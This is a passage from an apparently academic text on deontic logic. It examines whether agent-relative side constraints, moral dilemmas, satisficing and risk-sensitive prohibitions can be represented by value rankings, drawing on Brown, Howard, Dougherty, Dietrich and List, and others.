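Norms with a probability threshold raise another problem for the hidden value. Suppose the drone chooses at random between a short route worth 140, which certainly crosses the playground, and a long route worth 100, which certainly avoids it. Let p be the chance that it takes the long route. The norm permits any p of at least 0.75, and the best permitted policy sets p at 0.75, for an expected reward of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 140 = 110.

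If the hidden value is a for the long route and b for the short one, its expected value is pa + (1 − p)b, where p is the probability of taking the long route. If a is greater than b, only p = 1 is optimal. The drone then has the intended duty to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75, but it also has a duty to avoid it for certain, which the norm does not impose. If b is greater than a, the drone ought to cross the playground. If they are equal, every policy is optimal and the duty disappears. No choice of a and b makes exactly the permitted policies optimal. Designers could instead base the value of a history on the odds the drone used when it drew lots, but they would have to consult the norm to know which odds it permits.

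## Whether one value scale can serve every agent

Horty's logic and Expected Act Utilitarianism use one value function to determine every agent's duties, but a side constraint gives each agent a separate aim. Bartha suggested letting values vary between agents, and consequentializers give each agent a separate ranking. Under both proposals, there is no longer a single answer to which course of events is better. Whether that loss is necessary depends on which choices the agents can face.

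### Two worlds and two agents

Brown represents a moral theory by a function R. Suppose an agent i must choose from a finite set A of possible worlds. R_i(A) is then the set of worlds that the theory permits i to choose. His condition of Agent Neutrality is that, for all agents i and j and every set A,

R_i(A) = R_j(A).

Under Agent Neutrality, the same options are permissible whoever is choosing. Any theory on which everyone maximises the same ranking of worlds must meet this condition, because the best worlds in a set do not depend on who faces the choice. Brown proves that a theory is of this kind exactly when it meets Agent Neutrality and two further conditions, which concern dilemmas and the effect of adding or removing alternatives.

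Side constraints violate Agent Neutrality. Suppose that in world w₁ Walt violates someone's rights and Ann violates nobody's, while in w₂ Ann violates someone's rights and Walt violates nobody's. Between these worlds, Ann ought to choose w₁ and Walt w₂. A single ranking for both agents would have to place w₁ both above and below w₂. In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet reaches the same conclusion about a restriction on killing.

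### Rankings centred on an agent

Someone might reply that Ann and Walt do share an aim, which each would express as "that I violate no rights". Brown compares them to two runners who both want to win, although a different result counts as winning for each. To represent such an aim, he ranks centred worlds, which are pairs of a world and an agent. If respect for rights is all that matters, ⟨x, i⟩ ranks at least as high as ⟨y, j⟩ when i violates no more rights in x than j violates in y. Ann and Walt can both use this ranking, and it leads Ann to w₁ and Walt to w₂, as the side constraint requires.

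Brown still denies that this makes the theory consequentialist. He defines "the good" as the thing that agents ought to maximise, so there must be exactly one such thing. But Ann only ever compares pairs centred on Ann, and Walt only compares pairs centred on Walt. No verdict depends on how a pair centred on Ann compares with a pair centred on Walt, so all three of these rankings produce the same duties:

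| Pair | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 | Ranking 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, centred on Ann | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| w₂, centred on Ann | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| w₂, centred on Walt | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| w₁, centred on Walt | −1 | 9 | −1 |

Brown proves that any theory that maximises one centred ranking also maximises many others. There is therefore no special reason to treat any one of them as the good.

The surplus does not matter to someone who only wants to derive duties, since any of the rankings will do. It is a problem for earnest consequentializers, because they would have to say whether Ann's violation is worse relative to Ann than Walt's is relative to Walt, and no fact about what either of them ought to do could settle that.

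### The same test in a branching tree

Brown's two-world argument requires Ann and Walt to face the same pair of worlds. He assumes that any agent can face any set of worlds, including worlds in which that agent never existed, and he admits that this is unrealistic. If only realistic choices count, a world that one person could choose may be one that nobody else could. Agent Neutrality would then impose no real constraint. Brown acknowledges this but does not pursue it.

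The histories in a stit tree behave this way, at least if time passes in discrete steps. Any two histories share a past and divide at one moment. Any choice before that moment that contains one also contains the other, and no moment after it lies on both. An agent can therefore choose between them only at the moment where they divide, so agents who act at different moments never choose between the same two histories.

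This allows one value function to give every agent a side constraint. Each history starts with a value of 0 and loses 1 for a forbidden choice at its first moment of choice, 1/3 for one at the second, 1/9 for one at the third, and so on, whoever makes the choice. Forbidden choices at all later moments together can subtract at most half as much as a forbidden choice now, because 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. Histories that pass through the same moment share all the deductions from before it. Every history in a permissible choice is therefore better than every history in a forbidden one. As long as the agent has a permissible choice, she has a duty to avoid the forbidden ones, under both dominance and expected value.

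Suppose chance decides whether Ann or Walt chooses first. Whoever goes first can kill one person, which will stop the other from killing two people at the next two moments.

| Who chooses first | Kills one | Refuses, and the other kills two |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1/3 − 1/9 = −4/9 |
| Walt | −1 | −1/3 − 1/9 = −4/9 |

Both Ann and Walt ought to refuse if they go first, and the values are the same for both. The method also works for dominance when several agents choose at once, provided the disvalues fall more steeply, because Ann compares her options while holding the others' choices fixed.

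The function doesn't match a theory's permissions exactly, because it may rank one permissible choice above another. For example, if Ann is permitted to walk home either past the shop or along the river, the function may still rank one route higher. But it does impose the constraint on everyone.

### What a bystander ought to do

On this scale, a killing is worse merely because it happens earlier, which seems arbitrary. A natural remedy is to require that histories have the same value if they are alike in who does what to whom, but this requirement has serious drawbacks.

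One reason comes from a case by Mark Schroeder (not the Schroeder who wrote *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*), which Howard sets out in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*. Hans, Franz and Jens must each choose whether to kill to stop the other two from killing. Let H be the outcome in which only Hans kills, J&F the outcome in which Jens and Franz both kill, and so on. Suppose that a shared scale forbids each of them to kill, and that an extra killing always makes an outcome worse.

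- For Hans to have a duty to refuse, J&F must be better than H. Since H is better than H&F, J&F is better than H&F.
- For Jens to have a duty to refuse, H&F must be better than J. Since J is better than J&F, H&F is better than J&F.

These conclusions contradict each other, even though no two of the men choose between the same pair of outcomes. The scale with falling penalties avoids the contradiction only by giving different values to histories in which the same people kill. The value is −4/9 if Hans refuses and then Jens and Franz kill, but −4/3 if Jens kills first and Franz kills next.

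The requirement has an uncomfortable result for bystanders even without the assumption about extra killings. Suppose Clara controls a gate between Ann and Ben. If she opens it, Ann will be able to stop Walt by killing Ben, and Clara is sure that Ann will do so. If Clara shuts it, Walt will kill two people.

| History | Killings | Values without the requirement | Values with the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
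| Gate open, Ann refuses | Walt kills two | 2 | 1 |
| Gate open, Ann kills Ben | Ann kills one | 1 | 0 |
| Gate shut | Walt kills two | 0 | 1 |

Without the requirement, one scale can give Ann a duty to refuse and Clara a duty to open the gate, so that fewer people die. But it does so by giving the first and last histories different values, although Walt kills the same two people in both. If those histories must have equal values, Ann's duty to refuse means that both are better than the history in which she kills Ben. Clara therefore ought to shut the gate, which leads to two killings instead of one.

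Separate rankings avoid this. Ann's ranking can give extra weight to her own killings while Clara's counts Ann's and Walt's equally.

### Philosophers who accept the bystander's duty

Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, welcomes a result of this kind. He proposes that each agent should ensure that nobody kills one person to prevent others from killing more. Ann, Walt and Clara would then all have the same aim. A bystander who could stop Ann from killing Ben ought to do so, even knowing that more people will die. Dougherty finds this shared moral vision appealing. Ann's refusal would also no longer look like concern for her own moral purity, because everyone else would oppose the killing too.

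He also describes a principle that would support the same verdict. On this principle, an outcome with one killing that prevents two others is to that extent worse than an outcome with those two killings. The principle is compatible with a shared scale because the extra badness depends on what the killing prevents, regardless of who the killer is. It also avoids the contradiction about Hans, Franz and Jens. If Jens alone kills, his killing prevents two others, but if Jens and Franz both kill, neither killing prevents anything. J can therefore be worse than J&F, even though it contains fewer killings. Dougherty uses the principle to show that an agent-neutral theory could forbid Ann to kill, though he does not think the principle is true.

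Hammerton objects that Dougherty's rule is ambiguous, because "ensure" could mean three things.

- If it means "guarantee", the rule demands the impossible, since nobody can stop every such killing.
- If it means "promote", the rule tells agents to minimise preventive killings. Suppose Tom and Mary are each about to commit one, and you can stop them only by committing one yourself. The rule then requires you to kill.
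- If it means "honour", agents must show respect for the rule in all their own actions. You must not kill to stop Tom and Mary, but each agent once again has a separate aim.

The second reading creates the same difficulty for a shared scale with fixed weights. Let a preventive killing count as −10 and any other killing as −1, and suppose Tom and Mary would each kill one person to prevent two ordinary killings. If you kill one person to stop them, the four ordinary killings happen and the total is −10 − 4 = −14. If you refuse, the total is −20, so the scale ranks killing above refusing. Dougherty allows that complicated cases may need further principles, so he could give still more weight to killings that prevent preventive killings, but the same problem would arise with killings that prevent those.

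Kieran Setiya reaches a similar position by considering what people should want. *Iterating Badness in the Paradox of Deontology* (2017) reports his view that if you should not harm one person to benefit others, then in general you should not want anyone else to do so either. On this view, everyone, including the agent, should prefer that the agent not kill one person to prevent five killings, and a shared ranking could include this preference.

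*Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints* (2021) replies that Setiya's account fails to capture some features of constraints. It argues that in one case the agent's neutral reason derives from an agent-relative one. If that holds generally, the shared preference depends on the separate aims it was supposed to replace. Portmore finds both Dougherty's and Setiya's positions deeply implausible. He points out that, other things being equal, each of us ought to prefer that someone else break a promise rather than that we do, as even Setiya suggests. A shared scale cannot represent that preference.

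It is also unclear whether Clara has the duty Dougherty describes. She has a reason to protect Ben from Ann, but Walt's two victims have just as strong a claim to her protection.

Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, keeps value the same for everyone but makes accountability relative to the agent. On this view, Ann's truthfulness is no more valuable than Walt's, but if she could stop Walt from lying only by lying herself, she is not morally accountable for failing to stop him. Schuessler thinks this explains constraints better than the idea that the same lie has different values for different people. A logician who adopted the view would still need to record separately what each agent is accountable for in each history. Ann's duties and Walt's would then depend on different numbers, even though value was the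 same for both of them.

### Outcomes from the agent's point of view

Howard thinks that neutral value is enough, and that Clara can still prefer one killing to two. He proposes distinguishing outcomes more finely, according to how the agent thinks of them.

He starts from the fact that some consequentialists evaluate acts by the outcomes an agent expects, and an agent may think of one event in two ways. Lois Lane needs help to save the world but can make only one phone call. She doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman. She assigns a value of 10 to Superman's arrival and 1 to Clark's, and she is 99 per cent sure that the man she calls is the one who will come. The expected value of calling Superman's number is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91, and that of calling Clark's is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09. She ought to call Superman's number, although the same man would arrive either way.

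Howard draws a similar distinction between Franz's thought "I kill" and the thought "Franz kills". They represent the same event, but he counts them as different outcomes. The first is private, because only Franz can think of Franz as "I". Philosophers call such first-personal thoughts *de se*, and Howard calls his view de se consequentialism.

Let I_H be the outcome that Hans thinks of as "I kill", and similarly for Franz and Jens. Hans then chooses between I_H and J&F, Franz between I_F and H&J, and Jens between I_J and H&F. All three can use the same ranking, from best to worst:

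1. One other person kills: H, F and J.
2. Two other people kill: H&F, H&J and J&F.
3. I kill: I_H, I_F and I_J.

Hans, Franz and Jens each ought to refuse, because each ranks two killings by others above one he commits himself. Klaus is only watching and never has any of their first-personal outcomes, so for him one killing is better than two. Clara could likewise open the gate for Ann. The badness of I_F gives no one else a reason to kill to prevent it, since I_F is never among anyone else's outcomes.

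Howard answers Brown by arguing that if ought implies can, an option can be right for an agent only if that agent can choose it, so the set of options should vary with the agent. Brown had left open the possibility of restricting the options to realistic ones. Howard's restriction depends on who can think a thought, rather than on where histories divide in a branching tree.

An obvious objection is that when Franz is the speaker, "I kill" and "Franz kills" describe the same possibility, so they cannot differ in value. Howard replies that the value of an outcome can depend partly on how it represents an event, just as two paintings of the same landscape can differ in beauty. He concedes that such value is puzzling, but argues that any theory with constraints must give special importance to the first person. A deontologist who says "it is always wrong to kill" means that it is always wrong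 for you yourself to kill, and must explain why it matters so much that you are the one killing.

Histories in a stit tree do not include ways of thinking about events. The history in which Hans kills is the same whether Hans or Klaus considers it, so one number per history cannot distinguish H from I_H. To represent Howard's ranking, a logician would need to assign values to histories as seen by particular agents, which are much like Brown's centred worlds. Howard thinks centred worlds obscure the privacy that his view relies on, although he allows that the difference between varying the outcomes and varying the values may be formally trivial. Nobody ever chooses between I_H and I_F, so many rankings still produce the same verdicts.

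### Killing now to avoid killing later

Giving each agent a separate ranking does not by itself resolve the case in which Ann will kill two people tomorrow unless she kills Ben today. As in the case of the bomb she planted, giving extra weight to all her killings does not protect Ben. Dougherty observes that a constraint covering such cases would have to be relative to time as well as to the agent.

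Hammerton illustrates this with promises. Sita has made similar promises to three colleagues. Her promise to Chang is due today, and her promises to Ash and Bart are due tomorrow. If she keeps her promise to Chang, she cannot keep the other two. A rule to minimise her own promise-breaking requires her to break her promise to Chang. A moment-relative rule forbids her, at each moment, to break a promise at that moment, so she must keep her promise to Chang.

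Values can support the second rule if they change from day to day. A promise broken today might count today as −3, and one broken tomorrow as −1. Keeping her promise to Chang is then worth −2 and breaking it −3. Tomorrow, a promise broken that day will count as −3.

A fixed scale on which earlier breaches always count for more would also require Sita to keep her promise to Chang. But it would affect her earlier choices oddly, as it did Clara's. Suppose that yesterday she could arrange her diary so that she would break either one promise today or two tomorrow. On the fixed scale, breaking two tomorrow would be better. If values are relative to time, the three breaches could count equally yesterday, because all of them were still in the future, so she could choose to break only one.

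Philosophers disagree about whether constraints should always be relative to time. Portmore finds it intuitive that someone may break a promise to help a friend move if doing so prevents her from breaking similar promises on five later occasions. Derek Parfit argued that theories should treat "I" and "now" alike, so a theory that is relative to agents should also be relative to times. Hammerton disagrees. He thinks that if Sita had made all three promises to Chang, there would be strong grounds for letting her break one to keep the other two.

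Expected Act Utilitarianism can represent Sita's case, because keeping her promise to Chang makes it impossible to keep her other promises. It cannot represent Ann's case, which depends on the premise that she will kill two people tomorrow although she could refrain. The formula for Q assumes that she will choose as well as possible later, so it implies that she ought to refuse. That matches the side constraint, but only because the formula leaves out the two later killings that made the case difficult.

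Comparing whole policies does not help, since Ann's best policy is to kill nobody on either day. Horty's dominance ought makes no assumption about what she will do later, but it gives her no duty to spare Ben. If each killing again has a value of −10 and killing Ben would rule out any killing tomorrow, killing him is worth −10. Refusing could lead to a history worth 0 or one worth −20, so neither choice dominates the other.

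A logician could represent Ann's case by assigning probabilities to her later choices, as the logic already does for Walt's. If she is certain to kill two people tomorrow, refusing is worth −20, and she ought to kill Ben unless a killing today counts more than twice as much as one tomorrow. That weighting would make the value of a history depend on who is choosing and when.

But calculating Q means working backwards from later choices, which is ambiguous when values change over time. Suppose that tomorrow Sita can break one promise to keep two that are due the day after. By today's values, all three breaches lie in the future and count equally, so tomorrow she should break the one promise. By tomorrow's values, she should keep it. The formula assumes that she will make the best later choice, but it does not specify which day's values determine what is best.

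## Dilemmas and permissions that depend on the alternatives

Even when values vary with the agent and the time, each agent has, at each moment, a single ranking of everything she could bring about. Some moral theories cannot be represented by such a ranking. They may forbid everything an agent can do, or permit an act only when some other act is unavailable. A theorem by Brown identifies exactly which theories a single ranking can represent.

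### The theorem

In Brown's model, an agent has finitely many available acts, each of which would lead to exactly one possible world. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of worlds such that, from every set of worlds, the theory permits all and only those that rank at least as high as every other world in the set. A ranking is complete if it compares any two worlds, and transitive if, whenever z is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as x, z is at least as good as x.

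Brown proves that a theory T is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets Agent Neutrality, which requires the same verdicts for every agent, and two further conditions:

- **No Moral Dilemmas:** T permits at least one option in every set.
- **Dominance:** if T permits x and forbids y in some set that contains both, then T forbids y in every set that contains x.

Brown's Dominance condition concerns whether a theory's verdicts stay consistent as options are added or removed. Despite its name, it is not about dominance between choices in Horty's sense.

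Half of the proof is easy. If T permits the best worlds according to a single complete ranking, its verdicts do not depend on who is choosing, and every finite set contains at least one best world. If x and y are both in some set and only x is among the best, then x ranks above y, so y is never among the best when x is available.

For the other half, Brown uses T to rank worlds, so that y ranks at least as high as x if T permits y when x and y are the only options. Since T always permits at least one option, any two worlds can be compared.

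To see that the ranking is transitive, suppose that z ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as x, but z does not rank at least as high as x. Then T forbids z when the only alternative is x, so by the Dominance condition it also forbids z when all three are available. If T permitted y among the three, it would have to forbid z in a choice between y and z, which it does not. So T forbids y as well. By the same reasoning, it forbids x. T therefore forbids all three options, which the condition against dilemmas rules out.

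This ranking also matches T's verdicts on larger sets. If T forbids x in a larger set, it permits some y there, so y ranks above x by the Dominance condition. If T permits x, no y in the set can rank above it, because T would then forbid x wherever y was available. The ranking is unique, because any two different rankings disagree about some pair, and only one of them can match T's verdict on that pair.

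### When every act is wrong

Suppose Ann holds a file that concerns both Ben and Dora. Ben has an absolute right to see it, and Dora has an absolute right that nobody show it to him. Ann's only options are to show Ben the file or withhold it. If violating a right is always wrong, both acts are wrong.

Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, describes a genuine dilemma as a situation in which whatever the agent does is morally wrong and an appropriate ground for blame or guilt. Ann's situation is not a genuine dilemma merely because she will regret either act. Suikkanen, in *Consequentializing Moral Dilemmas*, adopts Peter Vallentyne's distinction between prohibition dilemmas like Ann's, in which no act is permissible, and obligation dilemmas, in which an agent must do each of several mutually exclusive acts. According to Suikkanen, Sayre-McCord showed that obligation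 dilemmas lead to a contradiction only given further premises that are not truths of logic. Agglomeration and the principle that ought implies can are enough to derive the contradiction, so Horty's logic and Expected Act Utilitarianism, which contain both, exclude obligation dilemmas.

The expected ought cannot express Ann's prohibition dilemma either. The theory of absolute rights forbids both showing and withholding the file. In the logic of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, at least one choice is always optimal, so no assignment of values makes both acts wrong. If each violation has a value of −1, both acts are optimal and the logic permits both. If Dora's right counts for more than Ben's, Ann ought to withhold the file.

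According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier accepts that consequentialists cannot match such verdicts but thinks that any theory containing prohibition dilemmas is implausible. He claims only that every plausible theory has a consequentialist counterpart, so these theories are not counterexamples. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, and thinks that excluding them is good for consequentialism because it shows that the theory has some content of its own. Neither view will persuade someone who already believes that Ann wrongs somebody whatever she does.

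The same encyclopedia entry describes Martin Peterson's proposal to let the ranking run in a circle. If a theory forbids A, B and C, the ranking places A above B, B above C, and C above A. Each outcome is then worse than some alternative, so every act is wrong. Brown's definition excludes circles because it requires transitivity. Expected values exclude them too, because if one number is greater than a second and the second is greater than a third, the third cannot be greater than the first.

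Even if circular rankings are allowed, they do not fit absolute rights. A circle needs at least three options, and Ann has only two. Also, if C becomes unavailable, nothing outranks A, so A becomes permissible. But an act that violates an absolute right should remain wrong whatever else the agent could have done.

### Leaving outcomes unranked

A dilemma might instead arise because two outcomes cannot be compared. Suppose Ann may bring about an outcome only if it is at least as good as every alternative. If violating Ben's right is neither better nor worse than violating Dora's, nor equally bad, then neither act is permitted.

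Brown thinks this rests on a mistake about what it means to be among the best. Suppose he has promised to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain, and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral. She later learns that Salisbury cannot be ranked against Stonehenge. He has still kept his promise, because no sight in Britain is more impressive than Salisbury. In the same way, an act is one of the best if no alternative is better, and consequentialists must at least permit the best acts. Ann may then do either, so she faces no dilemma.

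Horty agrees with Brown on this point, since he counts a choice as optimal if no other choice strongly dominates it. Requiring an optimal choice to weakly dominate all the others would let the logic express dilemmas, but it would misclassify some situations as dilemmas. Horty's gambler, for instance, would do wrong whether she bet or kept her money, because neither choice weakly dominates the other.

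Suikkanen finds a similar difficulty in all five strategies he examines for building dilemmas into consequentialism. In one of his examples, you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and a demon threatens to give her 20 years of excruciating pain if you turn up. If keeping promises and avoiding harm can never be compared, this is a dilemma, but it seems obvious that you should stay away. A consequentialist could hold that the two values are incomparable only within a certain range, but it is hard to see what would support a particular range, except that it produces dilemmas where people already believe in them.

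*Why Impossible Options Are Better* (2020) instead recommends including acts that the agent cannot perform among the options. An impossible act that respects both Ben's right and Dora's could then rank above showing the file and above withholding it, so neither would be best. This means giving up the principle that ought implies can, at least in the form that requires an agent to be able to do what she ought. Van Berkel and Lyon's weaker stit logics also give up this principle when they allow an agent to have ideal histories that she cannot reach.

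### Good enough instead of best

The Dominance condition excludes some less dramatic theories. Many people think that an act is permissible if it is good enough, even if it is not the best available. Philosophers call this view satisficing. Brown considers a version on which an act is permissible if it produces at least 80% of the total welfare that the best available act would produce.

| Total welfare | When the options are 100, 80 and 120 | When the options are 100, 80 and 60 |
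|---|---|---|
| 120 | Permitted | Not available |
| 100 | Permitted | Permitted |
| 80 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 60 | Not available | Forbidden |

With 120 available, the cut-off is 96, so the theory permits 100 and forbids 80. When 60 replaces 120, the cut-off drops to 80 and the theory permits both. This change breaks the Dominance condition. No single ranking can match both sets, because it would have to place 100 above 80 for the first and level with 80 for the second.

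Satisficers can still say that more welfare is better. They deny only that agents must maximise it. But a satisficing theory then implies that there is no such thing as "the good" in Brown's sense.

The expected ought could easily be changed to allow for this. A choice could count as acceptable if its expected value is at least 0.8 times the highest available, and an agent would have a duty to do whatever all the acceptable choices guarantee. But adding the same amount to every value, which makes no difference to the expected ought, can change which choices this rule accepts. If the values are 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96 and the choice worth 80 is unacceptable. Adding 1,000 to each value raises the cut-off to 896, and all three choices become acceptable. With negative values, the rule can also produce a dilemma by accident. If killing Ben is worth −10 and letting Walt kill two people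 is worth −20, the cut-off is −8 and Ann has no acceptable choice. Requiring acceptable choices to come within a fixed amount of the highest expected value avoids both problems.

### How a new option can make an old one wrong

Permissions to sacrifice one's own interests also violate the Dominance condition. Suppose Ann and Ben have equally bad headaches and Ann has one aspirin. Most people would say she may either take it or give it to Ben. If she finds a second aspirin, she can relieve both headaches, and it now seems wrong to take one herself and leave Ben in pain. Relieving only Ben's headache may be pointless, but it still seems permissible because only Ann loses by it.

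A theory proposed by Theodore Sider, which Brown calls "self-other utilitarianism", gives these verdicts. It permits an act that maximises either everyone's total welfare or the total welfare of everyone except the agent.

| Act | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | With one aspirin | With two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve both | 1 | 1 | Not available | Permitted |
| Relieve only Ben | 0 | 1 | Permitted | Permitted |
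| Relieve only Ann | 1 | 0 | Permitted | Forbidden |

With one aspirin, relieving either headache produces a total of 1, so both acts are permissible. With two, relieving both headaches produces the highest total. Relieving only Ben's does not, but it does as much as possible for people other than Ann. Relieving only Ann's does neither. The new option therefore creates a difference between two acts that previously had the same status, even though neither act has changed.

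Sider's theory does not let agents favour themselves at a greater cost to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who needs two tablets to relieve her pain, when the same tablets could relieve equal pain in two strangers, one tablet each. Many people think she may keep them. Portmore describes a theory that permits this by also allowing acts that do best when the agent's welfare counts ten times as much as anyone else's. According to Brown, that theory violates the Dominance condition too.

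### What undominated choices can express

Horty's ought can reproduce some of these patterns with fixed values, because it leaves some choices unranked. Suppose an agent can take 5 dollars, take 4 dollars, or make a bet that leaves her with either 10 dollars or nothing. The possible values of each choice don't depend on which other choices are available.

| Available choices | Optimal under the dominance ought |
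|---|---|
| Take 5, take 4 or bet | Take 5, bet |
| Take 4 or bet | Take 4, bet |

Taking 5 strongly dominates taking 4, but neither can be ranked against the bet. When all three options are available, the agent ought not to take 4, though she may bet. When she cannot take 5, she may take 4 or bet. This pattern, which also appears in the aspirin case, violates Brown's Dominance condition.

The expected ought cannot produce this pattern. The bet must have an expected value of 5 to be optimal alongside the 5 dollars in the first row, which requires a 0.5 chance of winning, but an expected value of 4 to be optimal alongside the 4 dollars in the second, which requires a 0.4 chance. The expected ought always satisfies the Dominance condition as long as each choice keeps the same expected value.

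Horty's logic can express the whole pattern at a single moment with conditional duties. As *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) explains, an agent's optimal choices given a condition B are those that are optimal when histories that violate B are ignored. The agent above ought not to take 4 dollars, but given that she does not take 5, she has no duty to avoid taking 4.

Brown describes a moral theory with the same structure. People who think it makes no sense to compare one person's gain with another's might forbid an act only if some alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Ann can give Ben two units of welfare, give Ben one unit, or give Dora one unit. Giving Ben one is wrong, because Ann could give him two without making anyone worse off. Giving Dora one is permissible, because her gain cannot be compared with Ben's. If Ann could not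 give Ben two, giving him one would also be permissible.

Even Brown's satisficing example can be reproduced if each act leaves open a spread of values instead of a single one. Suppose that no other agent is choosing and that each act leaves open two histories, worth 120 and 95 for the act worth 120, 100 and 79 for the act worth 100, 80 and 63 for the act worth 80, and 60 and 47 for the act worth 60. One act then strongly dominates another only if its worse history is at least as good as the other's better one. When the options are 120, 100 and 80, only 80 is dominated, since 95 exceeds 80 but not 100. When they are 100, 80 and 60, only 60 is dominated. These are the satisficer's verdicts, although the spreads are artificial and do not represent real uncertainty about welfare.

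Brown accepts that partial rankings can fit theories of this sort but still doesn't count the theories as consequentialist. Several partial rankings fit each theory, because two acts that it permits could be either equally good or impossible to compare. As with centred rankings, having more than one ranking that fits need not be a problem for a logician who only wants to derive the right duties.

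Horty's ought also cannot reproduce some patterns with fixed values. Whether one choice dominates another does not depend on what else is available, so an optimal choice stays optimal when other alternatives are removed. But in Amartya Sen's example, a polite dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small slice of cake may take any but the largest. If the large slice is removed, the medium one becomes the largest and she may no longer take it.

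### Making the alternatives part of what matters

Sen's case appears in Dietrich and List, who propose a different way to represent moral theories. They ask which properties of an act matter in a given context, and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Let N(x, c) be the set of relevant properties that act x has in context c, and read ⊵ as "outweighs or ties with". Then

x is permissible in c if N(x, c) ⊵ N(y, c) for every available act y.

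Context can affect a theory's verdicts in two ways. The properties that matter may change, as when a theory counts welfare in some situations and entitlements in others. Or the same properties may matter everywhere, but whether an act has them may depend on the alternatives. Politeness works in the second way. Taking the medium slice is polite when a larger one is available and impolite when it is not, so a theory that ranks polite acts above impolite ones gives the right verdict in both cases. Satisficing also works in the second way, and needs only the property of producing at least 0.8 times as much welfare as every alternative.

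Dietrich and List prove that any theory that can be represented in their framework has a representation in which the same properties matter in every context. Some of those properties may then have to depend on the context, as politeness does.

Properties of this kind can also remove an apparent circle in someone's preferences. Dietrich and List discuss a case inspired by the philosopher Larry Temkin, in which someone must choose between curing one young person of a terminal illness, saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, and saving several billion from a very slight one. Suppose the total welfare is 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. She might prefer helping the 10,000 to curing the one, and helping the billions to helping the 10,000, because total welfare is higher each time. But she might also prefer curing the one to helping the billions, because she thinks it disrespectful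 to let one person die in order to spare others a very slight impairment.

The apparent circle in these judgments disappears if disrespect is a separate property of acts. Helping the billions is disrespectful only when curing the one is also possible. If every act without this property ranks above every act with it, and acts are otherwise ranked by welfare, all three judgments follow. When all three options are available, the agent ought to help the 10,000.

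The framework can also express Ann's dilemma about the file. Suppose the relevant properties are violations of rights. Suppose also that the empty set, which contains no violations, outweighs or ties with every set, and that no other set outweighs or ties with any set, including itself. Both of Ann's acts violate a right, so neither is permissible. Unlike Peterson's circle, this construction can produce a dilemma with two options, or with only one.

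This rescues the value-based view in some cases but not others. Dietrich and List call a theory consequentialist only if the properties that matter belong to an option regardless of context, so neither satisficing nor politeness qualifies. They call a theory teleological if ⊵ is transitive and relates every set of properties to itself, because ⊵ can then mean "at least as good as". Satisficing and politeness can take that form, so agents still choose the best option, but they rank sets of properties instead of outcomes. The dilemma cannot take that form, because neither of Ann's acts counts as at least as good as itself, and there the framework replaces the value-based view.

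The framework's informativeness also depends on which properties it admits. If it admitted a property such as "being this option in this context", it could fit any set of verdicts.

A stit logician could reproduce the polite guest's duties without adopting the framework or changing Horty's definition. The tree already specifies which slices are available at each moment, so a history can have the value 1 if the guest takes a slice smaller than the largest on offer, and 0 if she takes the largest. But the value of a history then depends on options the guest did not take. For example, eating a medium slice is worth 1 if a larger one was available and 0 if not.

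Muñoz (2020), in *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, gives a reason to think this sort of move undermines the case for consequentialism. He argues that consequentialism is compelling only if acting is simply a matter of producing outcomes. Otherwise there may also be what he calls responsive reasons, which come from the situation an agent faces, such as having already made a promise.

Muñoz's example is a villain who can make people disappear at will. In one case, five people will disappear unless the villain makes a sixth disappear. In the other, all six are about to disappear, and he can save either the five or the one. If he saves the five in both cases, the effects are the same, but in the first he kills someone and in the second he lets someone die. Anyone who thinks the first act is worse must give weight to the situation the villain was responding to, in which the sixth person was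 under no threat. Muñoz concludes that such a person can no longer claim that only outcomes give reasons for action. The larger slice that the guest leaves on the plate is likewise part of her situation, so a value function that depends on it includes a responsive reason.

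## Constraints when the outcome is uncertain

Suppose a moral theory ranks three acts whose results Ann knows for certain. Curing a friend's headache is best, doing nothing comes next, and killing an innocent person is worst. The values 1, 0 and −10 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0 and −10 million. Now suppose Ann can do something that will either cure the headache or kill an innocent person. With the first set of values, the expected ought requires her to do it if the chance of a death is below 1 in 11. With the second, the chance must be below about 1 in 10 million. Choosing either set just to fit the ranking therefore also determines how much risk of death Ann may impose on someone to cure a headache.

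Constraints are hardest to derive from expected value when outcomes are uncertain. Values that give the right verdicts about known outcomes also imply a verdict on every gamble among those outcomes, and that verdict may be wrong. Assigning 1 to permitted choices and 0 to forbidden ones avoids this problem, but only because it requires already knowing the theory's verdict on each gamble. Many theories with constraints don't include such verdicts. They forbid killing an innocent person without specifying whether someone may take an action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one.

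Pragmatic consequentializers, who rewrite a theory as a ranking only for convenience, hope to assign values that fit the theory's clear verdicts and then use them to calculate the missing ones. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, defends this use of decision theory by comparing it with mapmaking. Early explorers judged distances by intuition and were often wrong, but later mapmakers could use trigonometry to calculate distances from reliable measurements. Lee-Stronach thinks intuitions about risk are similarly unreliable, partly because people give small probabilities too much weight. But the calculation depends on its starting values, and absolute prohibitions make those hard to choose.

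### Infinitely bad outcomes

Suppose that preserving innocent life has lexical priority over preventing headaches, so that no number of headaches could justify a killing. If each headache has a value of −1, no finite value for a killing will fit this view, because enough headaches would outweigh it. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele therefore represent absolute duties with infinite values. Tarsney reports in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that they assign −∞ to every outcome of an absolutely prohibited act and +∞ to every outcome of an absolutely obligatory one. They offer this as a model of the verdicts only, since a Kantian's reason for not lying is not that lies are infinitely bad.

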